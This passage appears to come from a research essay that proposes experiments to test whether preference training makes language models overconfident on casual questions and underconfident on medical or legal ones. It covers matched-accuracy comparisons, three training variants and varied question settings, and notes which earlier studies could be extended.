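Suppose both gaps are +2 points in the base model, and training changes them to +12 for casual questions and −3 for medical ones. Then $D$ is 15 points. With 500 independent answers for each of the four gaps and confidence near 80%, the standard error of $D$ is about 3.6 points, so a difference this large would be easy to detect. If training changes accuracy by different amounts in the two domains, the evaluator has to match accuracy again at each stage. Otherwise, the hard-easy effect could produce the difference.

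Even a large $D$ wouldn't separate the effects of user approval from those of liability. A developer could do that by training three copies of the same model, one on ordinary users' choices, another on the choices of raters who follow a liability policy, and a third on preference pairs built only from an answer key. If the copy trained on users' choices is already underconfident in medicine, liability isn't needed to explain it. If the copy trained on the answer key shows the same pattern as the others, neither user approval nor liability is needed to explain the pattern.

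The last step is to ask the same question in different settings. For example, a question about the maximum dose of a drug could appear in a pub quiz, in a message from a patient and in a tool for pharmacists. The correct answer is the same in all three, so the evaluator can check that accuracy hasn't changed and then compare confidence. To test for liability specifically, the evaluator should also keep the wording and style the same and change only the stated use of the answer.

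| Explanation | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The gaps become similar when accuracy is the same | Opposite gaps remain at the same accuracy |
| User approval | Training on users' choices raises confidence more on casual questions than on professional ones | Confidence rises equally in every domain, or rises just as much with answer-key pairs |
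| Liability | Confidence falls in settings with legal risk although accuracy is unchanged | Only the disclaimers and referrals change |

Researchers have carried out parts of this design. LifeEval varied difficulty within one subject, the MMLU comparison measured six models before and after training, and *Know When You're Wrong* tested preference training without human preferences. Flathers and colleagues varied who asked about the same case. None of these studies matched casual and professional questions on accuracy or followed their signed gaps through training.

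The base-model comparison would be the easiest to extend, since MMLU already labels its questions by subject. Researchers could recompute the signed gaps for law and medicine from stored answers, although they would still need a set of casual questions. Outside researchers can make this comparison only for models whose base versions are public. The companies with the most users and the greatest legal exposure often release only the finished assistant, so they would have to make the comparison themselves.
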